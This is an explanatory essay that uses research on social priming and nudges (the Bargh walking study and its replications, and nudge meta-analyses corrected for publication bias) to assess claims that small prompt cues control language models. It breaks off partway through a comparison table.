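# What priming and nudge research teaches about claims that small cues control language models

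## What does it mean to say that a small cue controls a language model?

Large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that take in text and generate more text in reply. People who use and study these models often report that a minor detail changes the output, such as a polite phrase in the question, the order of the answer options, or a trace of something in the text the developer trained the model on. Psychologists and behavioural economists had already reported similar effects in people, which they called priming and nudging.

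A cue is a small feature of the input or setting, such as a word, a default or a highlight, that someone credits with changing behaviour. For example, a "bestseller" sticker on one book in a shop display may bring in buyers, even though the book itself is the same without it.

Priming is the effect that encountering one thing has on a person's response to the next. Someone who has just read the word "nurse" will generally recognise the word "doctor" faster than someone who has just read "cat". *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain semantic priming, in which one word makes related words easier to bring to mind. Social priming is the bolder idea that incidental exposure to words or images also affects judgement and behaviour. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people exposed to the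 word "professor" did 13 percent better on a trivia test than people exposed to "soccer hooligans". Another team predicted that words about old age would make people walk more slowly.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without removing any option or greatly changing the incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Thaler's example in UBS's *Can people be nudged into better behavior using choice architecture?* is a cafeteria where diners have to pass the salad bar before they reach the fries, burgers and pizza. Taking burgers off the menu or doubling their price would not be a nudge.

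### How a model turns a prompt into text

The text that goes into a model is called the prompt. Software first splits it into tokens, chunks of text averaging about four characters in English, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. The model then calculates a score for every token that could come next. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities and the software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next one.

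Suppose a model answers a question by choosing option A with a probability of 60% and option B with a probability of 40%. A single answer could be either one, so it is weak evidence about the model. A researcher who asks the question a hundred times would get A about sixty times.

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before applying softmax, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A 60/40 split between two tokens at temperature 1 becomes about 69/31 at temperature 0.5 and about 55/45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

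Temperature 0 can make a tiny shift look like total control. If a phrase lowers the probability that a model chooses A over B from 51% to 49%, a researcher would need thousands of runs at temperature 1 to notice. At temperature 0, the answer changes from A every time to B every time. Temperature 0 can also hide a large shift, since a phrase that lowers the probability of A from 95% to 60% leaves the answer unchanged.

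A sampling seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during generation, so the same prompt with the same seed should give the same text. But OpenAI describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic", and Anthropic warns that even temperature 0 does not give fully deterministic results. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

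Researchers cannot always set the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. With models like these, researchers can deal with the randomness only by asking each question many times and counting the answers.

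The exact version of the model also matters. Companies release new versions every few months and withdraw old ones. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list one model under a dated name, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and give its retirement date as November 30, 2026. Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer rerun old experiments on it through the company's ordinary service. Lin (2026) notes in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that providers also sometimes update a model without changing the name that users type. Chen and colleagues, whom Lin cites, documented substantial differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Readers of a paper that reports an effect "in GPT-4" may therefore not know which version the researchers tested.

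### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a cue controls a model is usually claiming that the cue is slight, that its effect is large, and that the effect holds across many tasks, wordings and models. Together, these make up a claim of strong subtle control.

Thaler and Sunstein made a claim of this form about people. Near the end of *Nudge*, in a passage that the blog post *Intelligent Design* (2020) quotes, they wrote that "seemingly small features of social situations can have massive effects on people's behavior" and that nudges are "everywhere". This combines three assertions, any of which could be wrong while the others are right: the features are small, their effects can be massive, and nudges are everywhere. The blogger saw merit in the claim but was unsure about "massive".

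The claim is much less remarkable if any of the three parts is missing. An instruction to answer in French has a large and general effect on a model, but nobody is surprised when a model follows an instruction. A stray comma that raises accuracy from 50% to 50.1% on every test is a curiosity. If a phrase doubles the score on one set of ten questions and does nothing on the next set, its effect may be specific to those ten questions.

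Judging whether a cue is slight can be hard, and counting characters isn't enough, because a few characters can carry a lot of information. In an example Lin takes from Gui and Toubia, a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may answer as if competitors' prices have gone up too. Only one digit has changed, but a higher price is real information, and a human shopper might draw the same conclusion. Changing answer labels from "(A), (B)" to "1., 2.", however, gives nobody a reason to answer differently. A cue is slight in the interesting sense when it gives no such reason.

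The claim that a cue works generally can fail in the most ways. A phrase might help with arithmetic but not with questions about law. It might stop working when someone replaces a word with a synonym, or its apparent effect might come from one favorable random seed. Lin advises against assuming that an effect in one family of models, such as GPT-4, will also appear in another, such as Claude.

### Where the cue sits

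Most claims that a small cue controls a language model are about cues in the wording of the prompt. Anyone can type such a cue, and it is visible to whoever reads the prompt.

Other cues are in the layout of the options. A researcher keeps the question and the answers the same but changes the answers' order or labels, or marks one answer as the default. These cues are the closest thing to a nudge. They are visible too, but easy to overlook, because somebody has to put the options in some order and may not think of that as a decision.

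A cue can also lie outside the prompt. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt, and a pattern in the training data may change them in ways that affect later, unrelated conversations. Researchers with access to the weights can also change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. A user can't detect either influence by reading the prompt, but a hidden influence isn't necessarily small. Researchers can change the activations a great deal without changing the prompt.

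### Measuring the size of an effect

Suppose a model answers 50% of test questions correctly, and adding "please" to each question raises this to 54%. The plainest description is that accuracy rose by four percentage points, or four more correct answers in every hundred. A press release could also accurately report an 8% improvement, since 4 is 8% of 50.

Psychologists often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their mean). This lets them compare studies that used different scales. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. At 50% correct, this is 0.5, so a difference of 0.04 gives a d of about 0.08. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the effect of "please" is well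 below small. It could still be worth having, since typing the word takes no effort, but it is hard to call it control.

Cohen's d can make a small change in a language model's answers look large, because d divides the change in the average by the standard deviation, and Lin notes that models often give less varied answers than people do. Suppose a cue moves the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.2. If the standard deviation is 1, as it might be among people, d is 0.2, which is conventionally called small. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for a model, the same change gives a d of 0.8, which is conventionally called large. It is safer to look at the raw change as well.

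An observed difference may also be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if the cue did nothing. People often misread it as the probability that the cue does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes around the observed one, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of studies. Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists.

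All three depend heavily on the number of questions. The table uses the same observed rise from 50% to 54% and assumes that the questions asked with the cue are different from those asked without it. The last column gives the power to detect a true effect of four percentage points.

| Questions in each condition | 95% confidence interval (percentage points) | p-value | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
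| 100 | −10 to +18 | 0.57 | 9% |
| 1,000 | −0.4 to +8.4 | 0.07 | 43% |
| 5,000 | +2 to +6 | below 0.001 | 98% |

With 100 questions in each condition the study is close to useless for an effect of this size. It would miss a real four-point gain about nine times in ten. Its successes would mislead as well, because at that sample size only a gap of roughly 14 points counts as significant. Any study that "found" the gain would have to report it at more than three times its true size. A power of 80%, a common target, takes about 2,450 questions in each condition. (Asking the same questions with and without the cue, and comparing the answers pair by pair, usually brings the number down.)

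Large samples are harder to get from language models than they seem. Ten questions asked 500 times each give 5,000 answers, but less precision than the table's bottom row shows, because answers to the same question resemble one another. Lin calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such answers as though each came from an independent participant. Repeating one question, even 10,000 times, does not show how the cue affects other questions, but it does help measure the randomness of sampling. For that purpose, Lin suggests that researchers could choose a precision in advance, such as a confidence interval of ±0.2 on a five-point scale, and keep sampling until they reach it.

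### Why look at research on people?

Claims about social priming had the same three-part form. The cue was a few words, the reported effect was a visible change in behaviour, and the proposed explanation was a general "perception-behaviour link", on which thinking about a trait makes people act it out. Mac Giolla and colleagues observe that if this were right, priming could be an unprecedented tool for influencing human behaviour, and people say similar things about prompts.

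Other psychologists then tested the priming claims rigorously. The most direct test was the close replication, which repeats a study using the original method as exactly as possible. A conceptual replication deliberately changes the method to see whether the idea holds in a new setting. This is useful for developing a theory, but when the replication fails, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new setting was different. A close replication leaves less room for that doubt. Psychologists have now carried out dozens of close replications on social priming, some with the original researchers and many without them.

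## What happened when other laboratories repeated social priming studies?

The most famous of these replications concern an experiment on walking speed. In 1996 the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 students at New York University what looked like a language test. Each of its 30 items listed five jumbled words, and the student had to make a grammatical sentence from four of them. One version contained words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle", "grey" and "retired". The other used neutral words like "thirsty" and "clean". The researchers left out any word about slowness, so that if the students walked more slowly, the words must have called up a stereotype of old people that included slow walking.

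Afterwards, the experimenter thanked the student and said the elevator was down the hall. An assistant sitting in the corridor, pretending to wait for a professor, used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's first 9.75 metres. Students who had worked with the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got almost the same times, 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. The differences correspond to a Cohen's d of 1.04 and 0.79, which are very large effects for a few words on a worksheet.

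The students seemed unaware of any link between the words and old age. In a separate group of 19, only one noticed it. In another experiment in the same paper, students who unscrambled words about rudeness interrupted a conversation sooner than students who got words about politeness. By 2012 other authors had cited the paper almost 2,000 times.

### Failures that did not look like failures

The first weak results came two years after the original study, when Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran two studies that included the same comparison between old-age words and neutral words (*Seeing one thing and doing another*, 1998). Neither effect was significant. *Elderly Priming*, a 2026 reanalysis on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, puts them at d = 0.25 and 0.29, about a quarter to a third of the original size.

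The paper's main result was that participants who had also judged a particular old person, Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother, walked away faster than everyone else. The abstract reports this reversal but not the missing slowdown. In the body, the team called the weak result "somewhat surprising" and suggested that a judgement task between the words and the walk had eliminated the effect. They were treating the task as a moderator, a condition that makes an effect larger, smaller or reversed.

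Other teams found moderators too. Schupp, Giannouli and Surendran, in *Florida Priming Effect*, describe two of these studies. In 2002 Hull and colleagues reported that the old-age words slowed people who habitually reflect on themselves. In 2006 Cesario and colleagues, who used pictures instead of words, reported that participants who liked old people slowed down and participants who disliked them sped up. In both cases the plain comparison with a control group was not significant, but the papers counted as support for priming because they seemed to show when it works. (One team, in 2011, did find a clear slowdown, with a d of 0.70.)

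### What the experimenters expected

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the basic comparison. They tested 120 students in Brussels, twice as many as in both original walking studies combined, and timed them with infrared sensors hidden in the corridor. The four experimenters knew nothing about the 1996 study, and only the participants opened the envelopes containing the tests. Students who got the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39. This small difference was the opposite of the predicted effect and far from significant.

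Doyen and colleagues then asked whether the experimenters could have caused the original result. People who expect a participant to be slow may talk and move more slowly, and the participant may pick this up. Doyen and colleagues recruited ten new experimenters for a second experiment and spent an hour with each, persuading half that the old-age words would make people slower and half that the words would make people faster. The first "participant" each experimenter saw was an actor who behaved as predicted. The experimenters could also see which words each of the 50 real participants had received. The experimenters timed the walk with a stopwatch because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the infrared sensors were unreliable.

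The table gives the average walking times in seconds.

| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

When the experimenters expected slowness, the sensors showed that people given the old-age words took 0.43 seconds longer. When the experimenters expected speed, the sensors showed almost no difference, but the stopwatch times were 0.63 seconds shorter for people given those words, so the speedup appeared only in the manual timing. The expectations also seem to have affected all participants, whichever words they got. By the sensors, those whose experimenter expected slowness took 6.75 seconds on average, and the rest took 6.04.

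Doyen and colleagues thought that the words and the experimenter's behaviour had worked together, so they did not dismiss priming altogether. But each average in the table for their second experiment comes from only about a dozen people, so the exact sizes of the effects are not very reliable.

It is also unclear whether the experimenter's expectations explain the 1996 result. Bargh and colleagues state that the experimenter packed the tests in advance and picked packets at random, so Doyen and colleagues were wrong to write that the original paper reported no precautions to keep him from knowing who had received which words. But the protection was imperfect. He had handled the materials, and he came back into the room after the student had finished with them, when a glance at the page would have shown him which words the student had received.

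### Bargh's reply and Kahneman's letter

Bargh responded in March 2012 with an angry blog post titled "Nothing in their heads". The science journalist Ed Yong, whom the post also attacked, went through its arguments one by one in *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor* (2012).

Bargh insisted that the original experimenter could not have influenced anyone. He also listed differences that might have removed the effect in Brussels. He wrote that Doyen's team had told participants to "go straight down the hall", which would make them think about their walking. Those words do not appear in the paper by Doyen and colleagues, and Bargh's own experimenter had also pointed students down the hall. Bargh thought that the Brussels test contained too many old-age words, although he had written elsewhere that more such words make the expected behaviour more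 likely. He also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had at least surveyed 80 people about which adjectives they link with old age, while Bargh had not checked the stereotype among his own participants.

Axel Cleeremans, one of the Brussels researchers, told Yong, "If the effect were truly robust, it shouldn't depend on minute differences." His group later ran another replication designed to meet Bargh's objections. According to Replication Index, it also failed.

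A more consequential response came from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had given priming a prominent place in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. On September 26, 2012, he sent Bargh and other priming researchers an email, now public as *Kahneman’s Open Letter to Priming Researchers*. He called himself "a general believer" and shared their suspicion of replications by newcomers, who might miss the subtleties. But he also wrote, "I see a train wreck looming", and told them they were responsible for removing the doubts.

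Kahneman proposed a ring of five established laboratories. Each would choose a recent priming effect that it trusted, and the next laboratory in the ring would try to replicate it. The two would send people to watch each other's work, film the procedure, test enough participants and commit in advance to publishing whatever they found. He thought four successes out of five would restore the field's reputation immediately.

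The design would have answered most of Bargh's complaints, since believers in priming would have chosen the effects and supervised the replications. The researchers never carried it out. Bargh later said "I don't think anyone would believe me" when a journalist asked why he didn't rerun the walking study with better safeguards.

### What 30 people can show

Studies of 30 people produce misleading effect sizes even when the experimenter is unbiased. With 15 people in each group, a difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the test statistic *t* is above about 2.05. For two groups of *n* people each, the effect size d is *t* × √(2/*n*), so the smallest significant d is 2.05 × √(2/15), or about 0.75.

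Now suppose the old-age words really do slow people down, with a true d of 0.42. As in the earlier example of adding "please" to test questions, a study can succeed only if it happens to overestimate the effect. The power is about 20%, and the successful studies report an average effect of a little under 1, more than double the true effect. If journals publish mainly these studies, readers will see mostly exaggerated effects.

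Two successes in a row, as in the 1996 paper, would happen about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Even if the true d were 0.9, they would happen only about 44% of the time. The low figure means that if the true effect was moderate, something else probably helped, though 4% is not the probability that the 1996 result was a fluke. That something else could have been luck, unreported attempts, or an oddity of the setup. For instance, Replication Index suggests that the word "Florida" may have made New York students think of a relaxed Southern pace of life instead of old age. A study with 80% power for a d of 0.42 would have needed about 90 people in each group.

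The figure of 0.42 is an estimate from Replication Index, which pooled 15 tests of the old-age effect from eight articles published by 2012 and corrected the average for publication bias. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.71. The true effect also seems to vary between setups, and its predicted range in a new one is −0.10 to 1.03. The earlier evidence was therefore compatible with almost any result, including the Brussels failure, and was not the solid body of evidence Bargh believed it to be. Several laboratories also had failures that they never published, and including those would probably lower the average.

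By the same arithmetic, Doyen and colleagues' first experiment, with 60 people in each group, would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original ones, but it had only about a 63% chance of detecting a d of 0.42. Its result was therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

### Seventy close replications

The walking study is a single finding, and its failure might be weak evidence about the rest of social priming. Mac Giolla and colleagues therefore collected the close replications they could find across the field, 70 replications of 49 findings in total. They preregistered the project by making a time-stamped public record of their search rules and main analysis before analysing the data.

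The original studies had 63 participants on average, and the replications had 434. The average effect size (d) fell from 0.72 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications. Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction. The original papers reported all 49 findings as significant, but when Mac Giolla and colleagues recalculated the p-values, eight were between 0.052 and 0.079, just above the threshold for significance.

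The best predictor of success was whether the replication team included at least one author of the original study. Of the 18 attempts that did, 12 succeeded, and the average effect size (d) was 0.40. None of the other 52 attempts succeeded, and their average d was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

Zero successes in 52 replications is close to what chance would produce if none of the effects existed. Chance alone makes about 2.5% of such tests significant in the predicted direction, or one or two out of 52, and there is roughly a 27% chance of getting none. If each replication had had even a 20% chance of succeeding, all 52 would fail only about once in 100,000 tries.

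Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt that the original authors did so much better because they had skills that others lacked, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. Only one of 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the failures. This pattern suggests that researchers ran small studies, chose among several analyses and didn't publish disappointing results. But it isn't proof, because all 12 successes came from original authors, and with so few cases it is hard to separate the effects of authorship, small samples and a lack of preregistration.

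The 52 independent replications were not a random sample of the field. They covered only 35 findings out of a very large literature, and researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt. Mac Giolla and colleagues therefore claim that the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in social priming, which is weaker than claiming that no such effect exists.

### An average that points the other way

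In *Priming Behavior* (2023), a much larger review, Dai, Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon". Their meta-analysis combined the results of 351 studies of how primes affect behaviour and found an average d of 0.37.

The main difference between the two reviews is that Mac Giolla and colleagues analysed replications, while Dai and colleagues averaged mostly original studies, on a broader range of primes. If the original results are exaggerated, their average will be too, however many studies it includes. Dai and colleagues tried several corrections for publication bias and got estimates from 0.03 to 0.29, depending on what they assumed about the missing studies. They considered the assumptions behind the lowest estimate inappropriate for their data.

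The average d was 0.02 among the 13 effects from preregistered research and 0.37 among the other 843. This is their most telling comparison, because it doesn't depend on such assumptions.

Dai and colleagues warn that 13 effects are too few to settle anything. They also note that most of the preregistered studies were replications, that replicators make choices that can hide a real effect, and that failed replications may now be easier to publish than successful ones. These are fair points. The confidence interval for the preregistered effects runs from −0.20 to 0.24, so a small effect is possible. But the interval excludes the overall average of 0.37, and the results of the 52 independent replications are consistent with it (though some of the same studies may be in both reviews). The evidence counts heavily against the large effects that made social priming famous, though it doesn't rule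 out that some primes have a modest effect on behaviour.

### Could hidden conditions explain the failures?

In 2014, Cesario, and separately Stroebe and Strack, defended priming against failed replications by arguing that it depends on context. The culture, the period, the participants' attitudes and small details of the procedure might all matter, and nobody yet has a theory of which ones do. On this view, a failed replication tells us very little, because the original finding may have been false or some necessary condition may have been absent.

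The argument is right that context can matter. If attitudes toward old people determine whether a primed person walks faster or slower, as Cesario's team reported, a study that ignores attitudes could average the two responses and find no effect. But if nobody specifies the condition in advance, a defender can always suggest another one after a failure, and no result could count against the claim.

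The psychologist Daniel Simons made a related objection, also in 2014. He argued that a finding adds little to knowledge if only one team can produce the effect and that team cannot say what conditions it needs. He accepted that researchers who repeat their own result provide initial evidence for it, but he thought that only independent teams can verify it.

The replications can also be used to test the defence that hidden conditions switch priming on and off. If that were true, some of the 52 independent attempts would probably have met the right conditions by accident, and the results would vary more than they would by chance alone. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that chance accounts for virtually all the variation, as it would if the true effect were about zero every time. For the defence to work, all 52 attempts would have had to miss the right conditions.

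Even if the defence succeeded, it would support a much smaller claim than the one that originally excited people, which was that a slight cue could have a large effect on people in general. An effect that disappears when the participants are Belgian, or when the instructions mention the hall, might still interest a psychologist, but it would be useless as a general tool for influencing behaviour.

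### Semantic priming is a different matter

The failures do not extend to semantic priming, in which a word makes people quicker to recognise related words. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) note in *Priming of Social Distance?* that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated this kind of effect. Typical experiments measure each person many times, both with and without a related prime, so they can detect very small differences.

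Williams and Bargh reported in 2008 that people who plotted two distant points on graph paper felt less close to their families than people who plotted two nearby points (d = 0.76). Pashler and colleagues could not replicate this result. They had a computer give the instructions and collect the answers, so that the experimenter couldn't know who had plotted which points. On a seven-point scale, the average closeness was 5.36 after distant points and 5.39 after nearby ones.

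They also calculated the size of a semantic priming effect. In one carefully run experiment, with 80 people who each gave 80 responses in each condition, the primes clearly sped up recognition, but d was only 0.06. This is a single study, and d is low partly because some people are much faster than others. Still, such a small effect makes large social priming effects harder to believe. For old-age words to slow someone's walk, the person has to read the words and think of old people, much as in semantic priming. That thought must then bring slowness to mind, and slowness must change how the person moves. Other influences can interfere at every step, so the final effect should be weaker than semantic priming. Yet the well-known social priming effects that Pashler and colleagues looked up had a d between 0.44 and 1.06, at least seven times as large.

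## How large are the effects of nudges on people?

Nudges are easier to explain than the effects of old-age words on a worksheet. Putting the salad bar first in a cafeteria changes what diners see and can reach, which could lead them to eat more salad without any hidden mental link. Researchers mostly disagree about how much a typical nudge changes behaviour and how much the results vary.

The best-known estimate of the effect of nudges is a d of 0.43, from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which pooled experiments on food, saving, energy use and other choices. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues first reported 0.45 from 455 effects, then corrected this to 0.43 from 447 effects in 212 publications. If half of people would do something without a nudge, a d of 0.43 would mean that roughly 20 more people in every hundred do it with one.

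The nudges were of three kinds. Information nudges, such as a letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours', change how people learn about their options. Structure nudges rearrange the options or change what happens if a person does nothing. The main example is the default, which takes effect unless someone picks another option. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend to do.

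The effects varied widely. In the first version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues estimated that 95% of nudges would have an effect size (Cohen's d) between −0.48 and 1.39, and that about 15% would backfire.

### How a selection model corrects for missing studies

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than null or negative ones. As in priming research, it inflates the results of small studies most. Mertens and colleagues found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as expected. They calculated that the average effect could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but they doubted that it was and kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

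A selection model tries to undo the bias by describing both the true effects and the filter between a finished study and a published one. It works like this:

1. Assume a shape for the true effects. The usual choice is a bell curve with an unknown mean μ and an unknown standard deviation τ.
2. Add chance error. If a study's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is *s*, its estimate comes from a wider bell curve with mean μ and variance τ² + *s*².
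3. Add the filter. Each result gets a relative chance of publication, *w*. A significant positive result might have *w* = 1, and any other result an unknown *w* that is probably lower.
4. Find the values of μ, τ and *w* that make the published results most probable. The corrected average is μ, the mean before the filter.

The probability density of a published estimate *x* is *w*(*x*)*f*(*x*) / ∫*w*(*u*)*f*(*u*)d*u*, where *f* is the bell curve from step 2. We can learn about *w* from the data because, without a filter, results just above the significance threshold should be about as common as results just below it. A sudden drop in the number of results just below the threshold suggests that studies are missing.

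Suppose journals contain 30 significant studies with an average d of 0.5 and seven non-significant ones with an average of 0.1. The plain average is 0.42. If the model estimates that non-significant studies had only a tenth of the chance of publication, those seven stand for about 70. The average over all 100 studies is then 0.22. (A real selection model also takes account of each study's standard error.)

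Two teams corrected the data from Mertens and colleagues for publication bias. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reports an average effect of −0.01 from a selection model, and 0.07 and 0.08 from two other methods. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The second paper used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines many models and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. Some of these are selection models, and others fit a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, then estimate the effect at a standard error of zero.

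The title chosen by Maier and colleagues is easy to misread, because they found no evidence either for or against an average effect. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.95 for a zero average against a non-zero one, which is almost a tie. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the average rose to 0.11 and the Bayes factor was about three to one in favour of a non-zero average.

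### What does an average of unlike nudges mean?

The behavioural scientists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the largest and smallest effects that Mertens and colleagues had recorded for food choices and for reminders.

The smallest food effect (d = −0.24) came from a menu for an imaginary restaurant that listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The largest (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when the portions were 50% bigger. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the pasta study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudging.

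The largest reminder effect in the meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues came from a study in which researchers texted teenagers about going to bed on time. The texts had no significant effect across all 46 participants, but Mertens and colleagues included only the significant result for the 20 white participants (d = 1.18). This added a selection bias that the original paper did not have.

Simmons and colleagues argued that the average of such results doesn't answer any useful question. Someone planning a reminder would want to know what it says, who gets it and what it is meant to change. They also thought an average effect of zero was implausible. Bigger portions and some defaults clearly change behaviour, so other nudges would have to backfire enough to cancel them out.

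Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that the nudges were very different, but pointed out that it was Mertens and colleagues who had pooled them. They also defended the average as the expected effect of a nudge picked at random, which matters to a government deciding whether to use more nudges in, say, healthcare.

They also argued that an average helps to interpret a single surprising study. Most people would trust a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 ratings over one with 5 stars from two, because they expect an extreme score based on little data to fall. The bedtime texts are a similar case, because the chance error in a study of 20 people is several times larger than the estimated spread among assistance nudges. Maier and colleagues therefore lowered the estimate from 1.18 to 0.07, close to the category's average. This is reasonable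 if bedtime texts resemble the other nudges in the category, which Simmons and colleagues dispute.

With hindsight, Maier and colleagues would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. They estimated that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.32 after correction, and that 21.5% of the nudges have a d above 0.3.

### Ten imaginary nudges

Suppose a city has ten possible nudges. Eight have no effect, and two have an effect size (d) of 0.8. The mean effect is 0.16, the standard deviation is 0.32, and the largest effect is 0.8.

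If the city picks a nudge at random, it should expect the mean effect. To judge how safely it can generalize from one nudge to another, it should look at the spread, which here is twice the mean. If it can find out which two nudges work, it can get an effect of 0.8 despite the low average. Finding them takes large trials, because with 15 people in each group, the best-looking of the eight useless nudges would show a d of about 0.5 on average by chance.

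A bell curve fits the effects of these nudges poorly. A curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about 31% of effects below zero, but none of the ten is negative.

Ulrich Schimmack made a similar point about the real data in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published on Replication Index in September 2026. Of the estimates that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91% are positive. The corrected bell curves are centred near zero, which implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. If the models are right, negative results are scarce because researchers did not publish them. Schimmack suggests instead that few nudges backfire, most do very little, and some do a lot. The published results alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically.

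Schimmack then estimated the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction. The estimate was 0.26 using the model from Maier and colleagues, and 0.44 using the kind of selection model that Szaszi and colleagues used. His own method, z-curve, which does not assume a bell curve, gave 0.37 for all positive results (95% interval 0.14 to 0.60) and 0.60 for significant positive results (interval 0.47 to 0.72).

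None of these numbers can replace 0.43 as the expected effect of a new nudge. The positive half of a bell curve has a positive average even when the whole curve is centred on zero. The z-curve estimates also leave out negative results, and a planner does not know in advance whether a nudge will backfire. Schimmack denies that nudging has any single effect.

His analysis is more useful as evidence against the idea that the published successes are mostly flukes. He estimates that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat (interval 60% to 79%). He expects real replications to do worse than this predicted rate, but it is far above the 17% success rate in close replications of social priming.

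Schimmack also explained why the pasta effect was so large. Customers who finished their plates all got the same score, which made the standard deviation small and inflated d. The same can happen with language models. When the effect was measured by calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.80.

### When the correction decides the answer

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. The average effect was d = 0.093 in the desired direction before correction for publication bias, and 0.000 after correction with robust Bayesian meta-analysis. The data were 63.5 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not.

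This result is less decisive than it sounds, because nearly all the weight went to a model that fits a straight line between effect size and standard error. When Hardaker and colleagues used selection models alone, the average was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. The straight-line model treats the whole difference in effect size between small and large studies as bias, although small studies may have larger effects for other reasons. For example, a researcher who talks to each participant may change people's behaviour more than a mass mailing does, but can reach fewer people.

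The paper is also mostly about things other than nudges, such as information campaigns and social comparisons. Hardaker and colleagues classed only 11 of the 144 estimates as nudges. For those 11, the corrected d was 0.169 in the desired direction, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.45, and it was again unclear from the data whether the average effect was zero.

Hu and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges in 2025 and also found that the estimated effect depends on the correction used. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that their average effect size was 0.27 before correction, 0.29 after they averaged over models of publication bias, and 0.004 after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

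*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) avoids some of the problems of mixing unlike nudges by covering only one technique, telling people what others do or approve of, in one domain, health. Across its 89 studies, the average benefit was small and disappeared after correction for publication bias, with moderate evidence that the true average was zero. Individual results still varied substantially.

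### Trials with no missing results

Researchers can study a complete set of trials instead of estimating what is missing from journals. For *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. In a typical trial, some people received the usual letter or email and others, chosen at random, received a redesigned one. The outcome was the number who did what the agency wanted, such as getting a vaccine or paying a fine.

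The table compares these trials with nudge experiments from academic journals. The details of the samples come from DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
| --- | --- | --- |
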